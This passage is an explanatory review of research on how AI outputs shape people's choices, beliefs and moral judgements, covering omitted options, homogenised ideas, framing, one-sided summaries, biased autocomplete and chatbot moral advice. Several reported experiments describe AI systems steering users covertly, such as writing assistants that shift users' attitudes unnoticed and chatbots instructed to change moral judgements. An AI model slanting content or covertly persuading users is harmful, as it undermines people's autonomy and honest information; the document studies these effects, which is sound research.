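Outside a game, people may not notice that an AI has restricted their options. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed a sales plan in which an AI had kept each driver of sales, such as advertising spending, within its historical range. Every participant missed this limit, even though spending more than ever before is an intuitive way to raise sales and noticing its absence takes no technical skill. The researchers suspected that the limit was buried in the text, or that people struggled to imagine alternatives to what the AI had done, as in the fault-tree result.

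An AI can also widen the set of options people consider. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people weighing a personal decision met AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system added a third option to their original two, consideration of alternatives outside the original set increased more than sevenfold. This is good evidence that people will consider an option they had not mentioned, but it does not show that they chose better. Since the AI presented only one new option, people may have become as attached to the longer list as they were to the original.

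### Many people, one model

A list of options from an AI may help each person who uses it but reduce the variety of ideas when many people use the same source. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). The diversity estimate comes from only six results, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

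In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) show where in the process the convergence arises. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. One group wrote alone, another first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphor before the AI offered ways to explain it. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers and scored its similarity to the average of the other metaphors on the same topic from the same group.

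| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI helps explain the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI supplied them, but stayed about as varied as before when it only helped explain them. The explanations did become more alike, so the AI still influenced style. Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, but they lost most of that advantage when they started from the AI's ideas.

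Individual writers had little reason to avoid the AI's ideas. Independent readers rated the metaphors that involved AI three to four points higher on a 100-point scale for aptness and quality of explanation, without knowing which ones they were. Native speakers' metaphors also scored about five points higher for novelty and surprise when they involved AI. The improvements were concentrated among the weaker metaphors, so the AI helped people avoid bad ideas more than it helped them find excellent ones.

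Changing the model or its instructions may not restore the variety. Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every model's set was less varied than every human group's, including the group that had started from AI ideas. Making the models' output more random helped only up to a point, beyond which one model began to produce gibberish.

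People who delegate a choice entirely may converge too. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that choices made by AI agents on people's behalf were less distinctive and less diverse than the people's own. In one study, agents with personal information about the user chose more distinctive items than the user had (d = 0.74). But the researchers had removed each participant's own picks from the agents' options. If those picks tended to be popular, removing them would by itself push the agents towards unusual items, so this is weak evidence that personalisation solves the problem.

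### A complaint with a missing answer

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop that a new table has arrived with a cracked leg. The manager asks a chatbot for three possible responses, and it offers a 10% refund, a replacement table in four weeks, or a voucher. The best response is to send a spare leg that afternoon. The manager knows that the workshop keeps spare legs, but the chatbot does not list this option because it lacks that information.

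The fault-tree result predicts that she will overestimate how complete the list is and never think of the workshop. The sales-plan study supports this most directly, since its participants also overlooked an ordinary business option that an AI had left out. The original fault-tree experiments are less direct evidence because they measured probability estimates. A person may underestimate the probability of "other causes" and still think of one when a decision depends on it.

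Fixation instead predicts that the manager will look further but come up with a 15% refund or a refund plus a voucher. The distances in Fan and colleagues' experiment and the similar metaphors fit this prediction. Both experiments also suggest that she would be more likely to keep the spare leg in mind if she wrote down her own ideas before asking the AI. Neither experiment had a known best answer that the AI left out, so they don't show how often people miss such an answer.

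Defaults and the order of the list mostly affect which of the three responses she picks. They would contribute to the omission only if an easy first choice stopped her from thinking further, for example because the chatbot had already drafted the refund email. She might also stop because the chatbot's lists usually contain the best response and complaints are frequent, so a longer search may not be worth her time.

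To see how a useful list can still cause omissions, suppose she handles 100 complaints. Alone, she would find the best response to 50 of them. The chatbot lists the best response in 70 cases, and she picks it in 60 of these. In the other 30 cases she would have found it 15 times alone, but finds it only 5 times after reading the list. The chatbot has raised her total from 50 to 65 and made her miss 10 good responses that she would otherwise have found. A study that reported only the totals would hide those 10. To count them, researchers would have to decide at random whether people see a list with the best response, a list without it, or no list, and record every option they consider. (What observers think she should have considered may also affect how much they blame her.)

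Convergence makes the omission more costly if the shop belongs to a chain. If each of 20 managers, thinking independently, has a 10% chance of coming up with the spare leg, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the others can then copy the idea. If the same three suggestions reduce each manager's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one comes up with it falls to 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, and the chain will probably go on sending refunds.

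## Can an AI's wording change what people think and do?

An AI can influence people by stating the same facts in different words (strict framing) or by giving them different facts or arguments (slanted content). An AI uses strict framing if it reports a patient's chance of avoiding a heart attack instead of the risk of having one. It slants its content if it describes a drug's benefits but leaves out its side effects.

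Readers can work out one strict frame from the other, so if their decision changes with the wording, it is not because they learned anything new about the risk. Changing a decision after seeing slanted content may be reasonable, because someone who is given good arguments for a drug has learned reasons to take it. Most research on AI's influence tests slanted content, although researchers often call it framing.

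### The same facts in different words

Researchers have hardly tested how strict framing by an AI affects people. The obvious experiment would be a version of the disease problem in which an AI words the outcomes. The closest experiments so far vary how researchers describe an AI's accuracy.

In one of these, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The first 60 samples each came with an AI's suggestion, which was wrong for ten samples, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another had read that 80% were correct, and a third had no figure. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

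| Description of the AI | Errors on the 40/60 samples, with the AI | Errors on the 40/60 samples, after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors protects people more than emphasising its accuracy. The table fits this, but results under the two wordings did not differ significantly. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 7-point gap with the AI has a 95% interval from about −5 to 19 points, so the true framing effect could be zero or quite large. Students who had read "80% correct" also guessed afterwards that the AI had a higher error rate (35%) than those who had read "20% wrong" did (27%), the opposite of what a framing effect would suggest.

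Earlier results conflict too. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which the same two wordings affected how people used an automated aid, and one by Kim and Song in which the wordings made no difference.

Ordinary framing research gives good reason to expect that an AI's framing would affect people. A survival rate reads the same whether a person or an AI writes it, and expertise does not seem to prevent the effect, since physicians in several studies chose surgery more often when they read survival rates rather than mortality rates. The size of the effect is harder to infer. Patients may suspect that a doctor who mentions survival favours the operation, but they may not read the same hint into a program's choice of words. A chatbot's user can also ask for the figures to be framed the opposite way, and the chatbot may give both versions without being asked.

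In a conversation, the frame may originate with the user. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested language models with questions that stated either an action's chance of leading to a good outcome or its chance of not doing so. The models' advice was susceptible to this gain-loss framing, even though the underlying probabilities were the same.

More information may not solve this. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could first open up to four of seven information cards. They chose the safe option more often when the wording was about lives saved. With the cards, the difference in how often they chose it under the two wordings rarely fell to 10 percentage points or less, and for two models it remained between 28 and 66 points. However, a recent study by Ge and colleagues found that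 such wording had little effect on reasoning models, so many current systems may not have this problem.

The same paper also tested students and found a 19-point gap among those who opened no more than one card, but no clear gap among those who opened more. The students chose how many cards to open, so careful students may have both read more and paid less attention to the wording. Each topic appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics could explain part of the gap.

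### Summaries that select

An AI summary has to leave things out, and what it omits can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. About four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

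The summaries drew only on results already on the page, so the experiment tests emphasis, which lies between strict framing and slanted content. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of benefits had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who saw a summary of harms had attitudes 0.40 points less favourable. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy views by about a third of a point. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, but this difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

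Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, which is consistent with anchoring. But participants had no reason to suspect that GPT-4o had been instructed to ignore half the evidence. Some may have sensibly taken the summary as a sign that most of the evidence pointed one way. If so, telling people about the instructions should have reduced the effect.

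AI summaries of product reviews are a clearer case of slanted content. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reversed the judgements in Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews, so that a camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. Their 278 participants rated four products after reading the seller's description, again after reading the AI summary, and again after reading a set of real reviews, with the last two in either order. On average, the summary shifted attitudes in its own direction by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

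Negative summaries influenced ratings much more than positive ones, especially when they came first. In the fitted model, a negative summary lowered the average participant's rating by about 1.5 points if it came before the reviews and 0.6 if it came after. A positive summary raised it by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. The seller's description may already have given people a good opinion of the product, leaving little room for ratings to rise.

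The reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether participants read them first or second. Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as anchoring on the first source, which only the reviews could overcome. Part of the pattern may be reasonable, because a summary should add little for someone who has just read the reviews, while the reviews can add detail to a summary. Participants also said the reviews were more helpful, and when the two sources conflicted, the reviews influenced their ratings more.

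In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that five families of models changed the sentiment of the text they summarised in 26% of cases, without being asked to. They call this framing bias, but a summary that turns a mixed review into a positive one slants the content as well as the framing.

They also asked 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. The researchers describe this as a 32% increase, but it is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. They had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone of the reviews, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect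 of a typical summary.

Those participants were not spending any money. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues ran a field experiment with 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales platform, where the average price was about $62,000. Some shoppers saw no summary of a car's reviews. The rest saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths. It was labelled as coming from AI or from a human editor, or had no label. Because some summaries left out the weaknesses, this is a test of slanted content.

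Among shoppers who saw the AI label, 38 of about 22,000 bought a car after a balanced summary, compared with 87 of about 22,000 after a summary of only the strengths. Without a label, the numbers were 70 and 85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out the weaknesses therefore seems to have mattered mainly when people knew that an AI had written the summary. Choi, Ghose and colleagues suggest that the AI label made the weaknesses more believable, but the purchase records don't measure belief. The balanced summary with the AI label also led to the most requests for dealer appointments, so anyone who had measured only those requests would have drawn the opposite conclusion about its effect on sales.

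### Sentences that people adopt as their own

Autocomplete tools suggest words while people are still working out what they want to say. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued for one side, which affected both the opinions in their posts and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

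Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). These two experiments also tested slanted content, because the assistant supplied arguments for one side. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

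In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second used a tool that showed suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept with the tab key. The suggestions always favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the tool. People who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The tool also had a larger effect than the list.

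About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. The researchers take this as a sign that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between whole groups, because people who accepted no suggestions may have held different opinions from the start.

The second experiment deals with this problem better, because the researchers had asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while those who wrote alone did not.

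Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift; "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

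This resembles the finding by Schultze and colleagues that people still moved towards advice they knew was useless. However, learning that a source is one-sided does not refute its arguments, so someone who found an argument about fracking convincing could reasonably stay convinced after learning why the assistant had offered it. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade within days or grow with repeated use.

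Writing a sentence could change someone's attitude for several possible reasons. Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about testing accepts a suggestion to write in her essay that tests treat all pupils equally. She may feel uncomfortable that the essay goes further than her beliefs, and adjust her stated attitude to match it (cognitive dissonance). She may infer from the essay that she favours tests (self-perception). Or writing it may bring reasons for testing to mind and make the reasons against harder to recall (biased scanning), which is similar to how the selective accessibility model explains anchoring.

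The comparison with the list suggests that reading the arguments does not explain the whole shift. Writing may explain the rest, but so may timing, because people with the tool saw the arguments just as they were looking for something to say. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which is weak evidence against explanations that depend on adopting the AI's sentences, but they may have made the same points in their own words.

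*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, gives some support to biased scanning. Suggestions directed writers' attention at key moments and influenced which ideas felt natural to pursue next. Writers also reworked the AI's text to fit their own experiences and tone, and in doing so made its framing part of their own reasoning. The paper describes its evidence as not strictly causal. A direct test could have some people choose suggestions freely while others copy the same sentences as a typing exercise. Copying gives people little reason to feel inconsistent or to infer an opinion from what they typed, so if the copiers' views still shifted, biased scanning would be the likelier explanation.

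### How an interface describes a choice

Some studies use "framing" to mean a change in the form of advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants decided whether to call the police to help a man in crisis. Without AI, his race or religion did not detectably affect their decisions. It did affect them when a biased AI recommended what to do, but participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions when the AI's output was descriptive. This isn't framing in the strict sense, because a recommendation adds a judgement about what the person should do.

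Labels can also affect what people ask an AI to do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which people had an AI report die rolls for them and instructed it in different ways. One way was to set a seven-point slider from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, reports that dishonesty was 83% with this slider, compared with 24% when people had to specify a report for every possible roll.

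Unlike the rule, the slider hid what the algorithm would do and gave dishonest reporting a harmless name. Engelmann and colleagues tested these differences separately in a 2025 experiment with 788 people. Everyone used a slider to tell an algorithm how to report ten die rolls, and higher reports earned a larger bonus. Honest reports would earn £0.35 and ten reported sixes £0.60. Half of the participants saw the original labels, and the other half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Independently of the labels, half could preview the algorithm's reports at every setting before choosing.

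| Labels on the slider | Average setting (1 to 7) | Chose fully honest reports | Chose maximum over-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and profit | 4.80 | 11% | 31% |
| Honesty and cheating | 3.56 | 30% | 20% |

The moral labels cut the average bonus from £0.51 to £0.46, removing about a third of the money people gained by cheating. With the preview, people tried more settings (an average of 7.5, compared with 2.8 without it) and predicted the algorithm's reports more accurately. But the preview made no detectable difference to the settings they chose (an average of 4.28 with it and 4.09 without). They apparently understood what the algorithm would do and were no less willing to let it cheat.

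This may not be strict framing, because the labels may have conveyed different information even though each setting did the same thing under either pair. Compared with people who saw "profit", those who saw "cheating" expected the higher settings to bring in more money and rated choosing a high setting as less permissible. The ratings may differ because people took "profit" as a sign that over-reporting was part of the game and "cheating" as a sign that the researchers disapproved of it.

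If the labels worked only by changing people's expectations about the algorithm, they should have mattered much less to people who could preview its reports. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind, so the word "cheating" probably worked mainly by changing how people judged the act. Because the researchers wrote the labels themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether people would respond the same way if a chatbot called their instructions cheating during a conversation.

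## Do AI suggestions change what people judge to be right?

Advice from an AI changes many people's answers to moral dilemmas, at least when their answers have no real consequences. Why it does so is less clear. The AI's reasons may convince them (persuasion), or they may accept its verdict without judging its reasons themselves (deference). Merely considering an answer may also draw people towards it, as happens with arbitrary anchors. When people estimate a number, researchers can use the AI's past errors to work out how much weight its advice deserves. A dilemma has no agreed right answer, so whether a change of mind is reasonable depends largely on what caused it.

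### Advice with and without an argument

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, killing the stranger but saving five people. The researchers gave participants advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

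| Advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a very large effect, and adding an argument did not strengthen it. If the eight groups were about the same size, an argument changed the effect by −6.5 points on average (95% interval about −16 to 3), so it could have helped only slightly. By the same calculation, the moral advisor's effect was about 9.5 points larger than ChatGPT's (95% interval about 0 to 19), so people may have given the human source a little more weight.

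The true effect may be smaller than these figures. Krügel and colleagues excluded people who failed checks that came after the advice. If people who paid little attention to the advice were more likely to fail, excluding them would inflate the effect. The advice also dates from May 2023, and people may respond differently to the output of newer models.

The experiment didn't include a group that received no advice, so it can't show whether advice for or against pushing had more influence. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that 27% of their Japanese participants approved of pushing before they saw any advice. If Krügel and colleagues' participants started from a similar level, nearly all of the influence came from advice in favour of pushing. That is only a guess, because the two studies used different populations and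 questions.

People may not notice this influence. In an earlier study, from 2023, 80% of participants said ChatGPT's statements had not affected their answers, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*. But the answers they thought they would have given without the statement also tended to agree with it.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people everyday dilemmas in which their own interests conflicted with those of others. In one study, a language model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, but absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether each answer seems good enough and defer to it if it does.

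The researchers' evidence for deference is mixed. They looked for two signs of it and found one, which was that advice had as much influence without reasons as with them. They didn't find the other, that advice has more influence when it comes from a better adviser. People rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than a language model but followed the same advice equally from both. A model that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. Someone who defers to an expert should care about the expert's record, but an arbitrary anchor can influence people without a good record or reasons.

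When advice comes without an argument, people may also supply one themselves. Everyone who reads about the bridge knows that pushing would save five lives, so a bare recommendation to push can remind them of that argument. People may therefore be persuaded by the argument even if the advice has the same effect without stating it. A fairer test would use a dilemma whose best argument is hard to think of.

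Landes and colleagues' results also show that, as with estimates, people's stated trust in advice is a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people at first preferred the AI's advice in only 27% of dilemmas. They preferred it in 47% once they could see how good the advice was, and in 53.7% when they did not know its source. Some reluctance about AI advice therefore remained, but these preferences do not show whose advice would change a person's mind.

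### An escape or an anchor?

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it lets them escape the dilemma. Deciding whether to kill one person to save five is unpleasant, and any advice, with or without reasons, lets them stop thinking about it. *Justification optional*, the version of the study in the journal *AI and Ethics*, adds that this problem predates chatbots, but that they may make it worse by making advice so easy to get.

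Separate evidence suggests that people use AI to avoid moral decisions. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 people could make a real donation decision themselves or delegate it. They delegated more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. Delegating also made people feel less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. These experiments show that the motive exists, but they don't establish that it explains the bridge results, because people who receive advice still have to decide.

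The shift in the bridge experiment is an anchoring effect in the broad sense, whatever caused it. The alternative to the escape explanation is that the ordinary mechanisms of anchoring caused the shift. These require people to be uncertain, but don't require them to be uncomfortable. Tamura and colleagues found that people were more likely to reverse their judgement after reading an AI's counterargument if they had found the dilemma harder. This fits both explanations, because a harder dilemma gives people more to escape from but also makes their judgements noisier, and Lee and Morewedge found that noise strengthens anchoring.

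Everyday dilemmas help more in telling the explanations apart. Deciding whether to pick up someone else's litter gives people little to escape from, yet Landes and colleagues found that AI advice influenced such judgements. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation with four studies, also found that people often changed everyday decisions after contrary advice from an AI or a human. They had already decided once, so they didn't need advice to reach an answer. The wish to escape a terrible dilemma may add to the effect of advice, but it can't be the whole explanation.

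A direct test would give a random half of participants the option to decline to answer. If people follow advice mainly to escape the dilemma, many in this half should decline, and advice should change the overall share who approve of pushing much less than in the other half. If advice works by anchoring, there is no reason to expect people who dislike the dilemma to decline, or advice to affect the remaining people less.

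The bridge experiment showed no sign that a written argument strengthened the anchoring, as it should have if selective accessibility were the cause. However, the argument may have added little to what people already had in mind.

### Conversations about principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can change how people approach moral questions more generally. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules and duties, and the other from utilitarianism, which favours the act with the best overall consequences. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, averaging two or three exchanges per dilemma. After each discussion, they judged whether the harmful act in the dilemma was appropriate.

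In ten of the dilemmas, the harm brings about a greater good, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten the benefit is too small, so both principles reject the harm. A method by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski uses this difference to estimate two inclinations for each person:

utilitarian inclination *U* = share of harms rejected when the principles agree − share rejected when they conflict

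deontological inclination *D* = share of harms rejected when the principles conflict / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 9 of 10 harms when the principles agree and 6 of 10 when they conflict has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If they later reject only 3 of 10 when the principles conflict, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75. The total number of rejected harms falls from 15 to 12, but that total alone doesn't show whether the person has come to care more about consequences or less about rules.

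In one of their two experiments, Lyu and colleagues compared people who used the chatbots with a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Among the 274 American participants, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclinations (Cohen's *d* = 0.77) and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian ones (*d* = 0.67). The deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian inclinations by about as much as it raised deontological ones, but it had no clear effect on utilitarian inclinations in the other experiment.

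The other experiment measured 124 people's inclinations a week before the conversations, immediately after each one, and two weeks later. The table shows how far apart the two chatbots' groups were.

| Inclination | Difference after the conversations (*d*) | Difference two weeks later (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | 0.98 | 0.73 |

This experiment had no untreated group, but the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so practice with the dilemmas can't easily explain the differences between the groups. Lyu and colleagues take the follow-up results as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. A simpler explanation is that participants remembered some of their answers, since they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that deontological shifts fade faster than utilitarian ones, but the evidence for this is weak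 because the average scores fell by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16 points).

After the conversations, participants in the experiment with a control group rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and a ban on private gun ownership. The researchers report that the deontological chatbot reduced support for almost all of them by strengthening deontological inclinations. The estimated reduction for abortion rights was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

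These policy results are less convincing than the main ones because they are indirect effects. Researchers estimate them by multiplying the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations by the strength of the link between those inclinations and support for the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation only of the chatbot's effect on inclinations. Religious people, for example, may have strong deontological inclinations and also oppose abortion for other religious reasons, so changing their inclinations might not change their view of the policy. Comparing the policy ratings of the chatbot and control groups directly would avoid this problem.

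In another experiment, the shifts in people's moral judgements grew with time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as intended, by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the shifts were 1.04 to 2.07 standard deviations. The control conversations had no effect, so it is unlikely that just talking about a scenario caused the shifts. Participants did not notice the persuasive chatbot's aim and found both chatbots equally convincing. How much punishment people wanted did not change, so an AI that changes how people judge an act may not change how severely they want it punished.

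The evidence is also weaker for moral decisions that cost people money. Maier and colleagues found no clear change in real donations after people discussed them with ChatGPT-5.5. This may be because the model mostly went along with what people were inclined to do, whereas Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued for a fixed principle. People who received advice also had to state a preference before the conversation, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. The control group decided without stating a preference first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of stating a preference. Hypothetical judgements may also be easier to change than decisions about money.

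### Whose judgements change

Tamura and colleagues studied age differences by asking 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about the bridge dilemma and about whether to pull a switch that would divert the trolley from five people to one. After each person had responded to both dilemmas, the experimenter reminded them of what they had said and played a video of ChatGPT producing a counterargument to each answer.

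| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed their judgement | Older adults who reversed their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Bridge | 32% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08), but older adults moved significantly further on the six-point scale in the switch dilemma. They had also been more confident in their first answers, so a lack of confidence can't explain the larger shift. In the bridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgement scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that these adults may have used the AI to save mental effort. But only 12% of the older adults had used a language model before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so novelty is another possible explanation.

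Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed their judgement. This makes it less likely that people were deferring to AI in particular, but the study had no group that read the same counterarguments from a human, and none that answered twice without reading any. Some people would have crossed the middle of the scale on a second attempt anyway, and others may have felt that the experimenter expected them to respond to the objection. The reversal rates therefore don't measure how often the AI changed people's answers.

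People's existing beliefs limit how readily they accept an AI's moral verdict. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three experiments with 804 people in which an AI flagged unusual patterns in someone's decisions. In one scenario, a loan manager had rejected an unusually large number of same-sex couples. In another, a judge had ruled unusually often against companies in pollution cases. Liu and Moore expected liberals to accept verdicts like the one against the loan manager more readily, and conservatives to accept verdicts like the one against the judge more readily.

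In the first experiment, a participant with average political views was 0.59 standard deviations less willing to support an investigation when the verdict suited conservatives than when it suited liberals. In the fitted model, this gap was about 0.9 for someone one standard deviation further left and 0.3 for someone one standard deviation further right. Trust in the AI clearly followed this pattern in the second experiment but not in the first. The pattern appeared again in a third experiment, which asked people directly about their views on gay rights and the environment. People's general attitudes to AI did not explain the pattern.

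Contrary to Liu and Moore's prediction, political match made more difference to liberals than to conservatives, although all three samples leaned left. The results on investigations may also reflect something other than distrust, since someone who thinks that polluters deserve to lose may see nothing to investigate even if they fully trust the AI's statistics. The results on trust avoid this problem but are less consistent. None of the experiments measured whether a verdict changed anyone's moral views, so they show a limit on acceptance rather than on influence. Wolff's dissertation does measure changes of mind, and it also concludes that advice persuades people more when it fits their moral norms.

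### Cadets and a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to moral advice at work. In it, 62 American cadets on a military course spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians (option 1, about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (option 5, about 4 million).

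After the cadets made their first choice, their adviser told them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant choosing option 5. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The median choice moved from option 2 to option 3, a third of the way to option 5. The study could detect this partial shift because its scale had intermediate options, which a yes-or-no dilemma lacks. One cadet explained that killing only civilians "would make me a monster" and chose the next best option.

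The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 ended where they had started. Overall, 19 cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one, and only one finished with a choice that protected them less. Tossell and colleagues describe this as a rebound. The second piece of advice may have caused it, or the cadets may have returned to their own values after thinking again. All the cadets received the advice in the same order and none went without it, so the study can't separate these explanations.

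The robot and the human changed cadets' choices almost equally often, but with so few cadets the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points either way. Some cadets said they did not trust a computer's morals. At most 8% of the explanations at either stage said that the cadet was simply following the adviser, which Tossell and colleagues take as evidence against unthinking obedience. These explanations should be read with caution, because people in the 2023 ChatGPT study seemed to underestimate how much a statement had influenced them. The setting was realistic and the cadets knew their advisers well, but the decision was hypothetical.

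### Which way AI advice pushes

If advice moves people whether or not they find it well argued, the side the AI takes matters. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) studied this in *Human Realignment*, in the context of AI aids for judges. They asked three OpenAI models to decide 41 dilemmas and compared the answers with those people gave in earlier experiments and on a website. The models chose to sacrifice the smaller number of people in 64% of answers, compared with an average of 52% for humans.

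This kind of lean is a particular problem in law, because judges must apply the principles set by the legislature and the constitution, not their own or an AI's. German constitutional law, for example, forbids the state to weigh lives against each other. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked plane. Engel and colleagues therefore tested whether instructions could make the models follow a chosen principle.

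| Instruction to the model | GPT-4 chose to sacrifice the smaller number | o3-mini chose to sacrifice the smaller number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Treat human dignity as absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the instruction to treat dignity as absolute. The newer o3-mini followed it but hardly responded to the instruction to balance dignity against lives. These results are averages, and answers varied widely between dilemmas. Without instructions, GPT-4 consistently chose to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. In the bridge dilemma, it declined to decide in 50% of answers and chose not to push in 44%. A user who asked GPT-4 about the bridge would therefore rarely have been advised to push, although half of Krügel and colleagues' participants read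 that advice.

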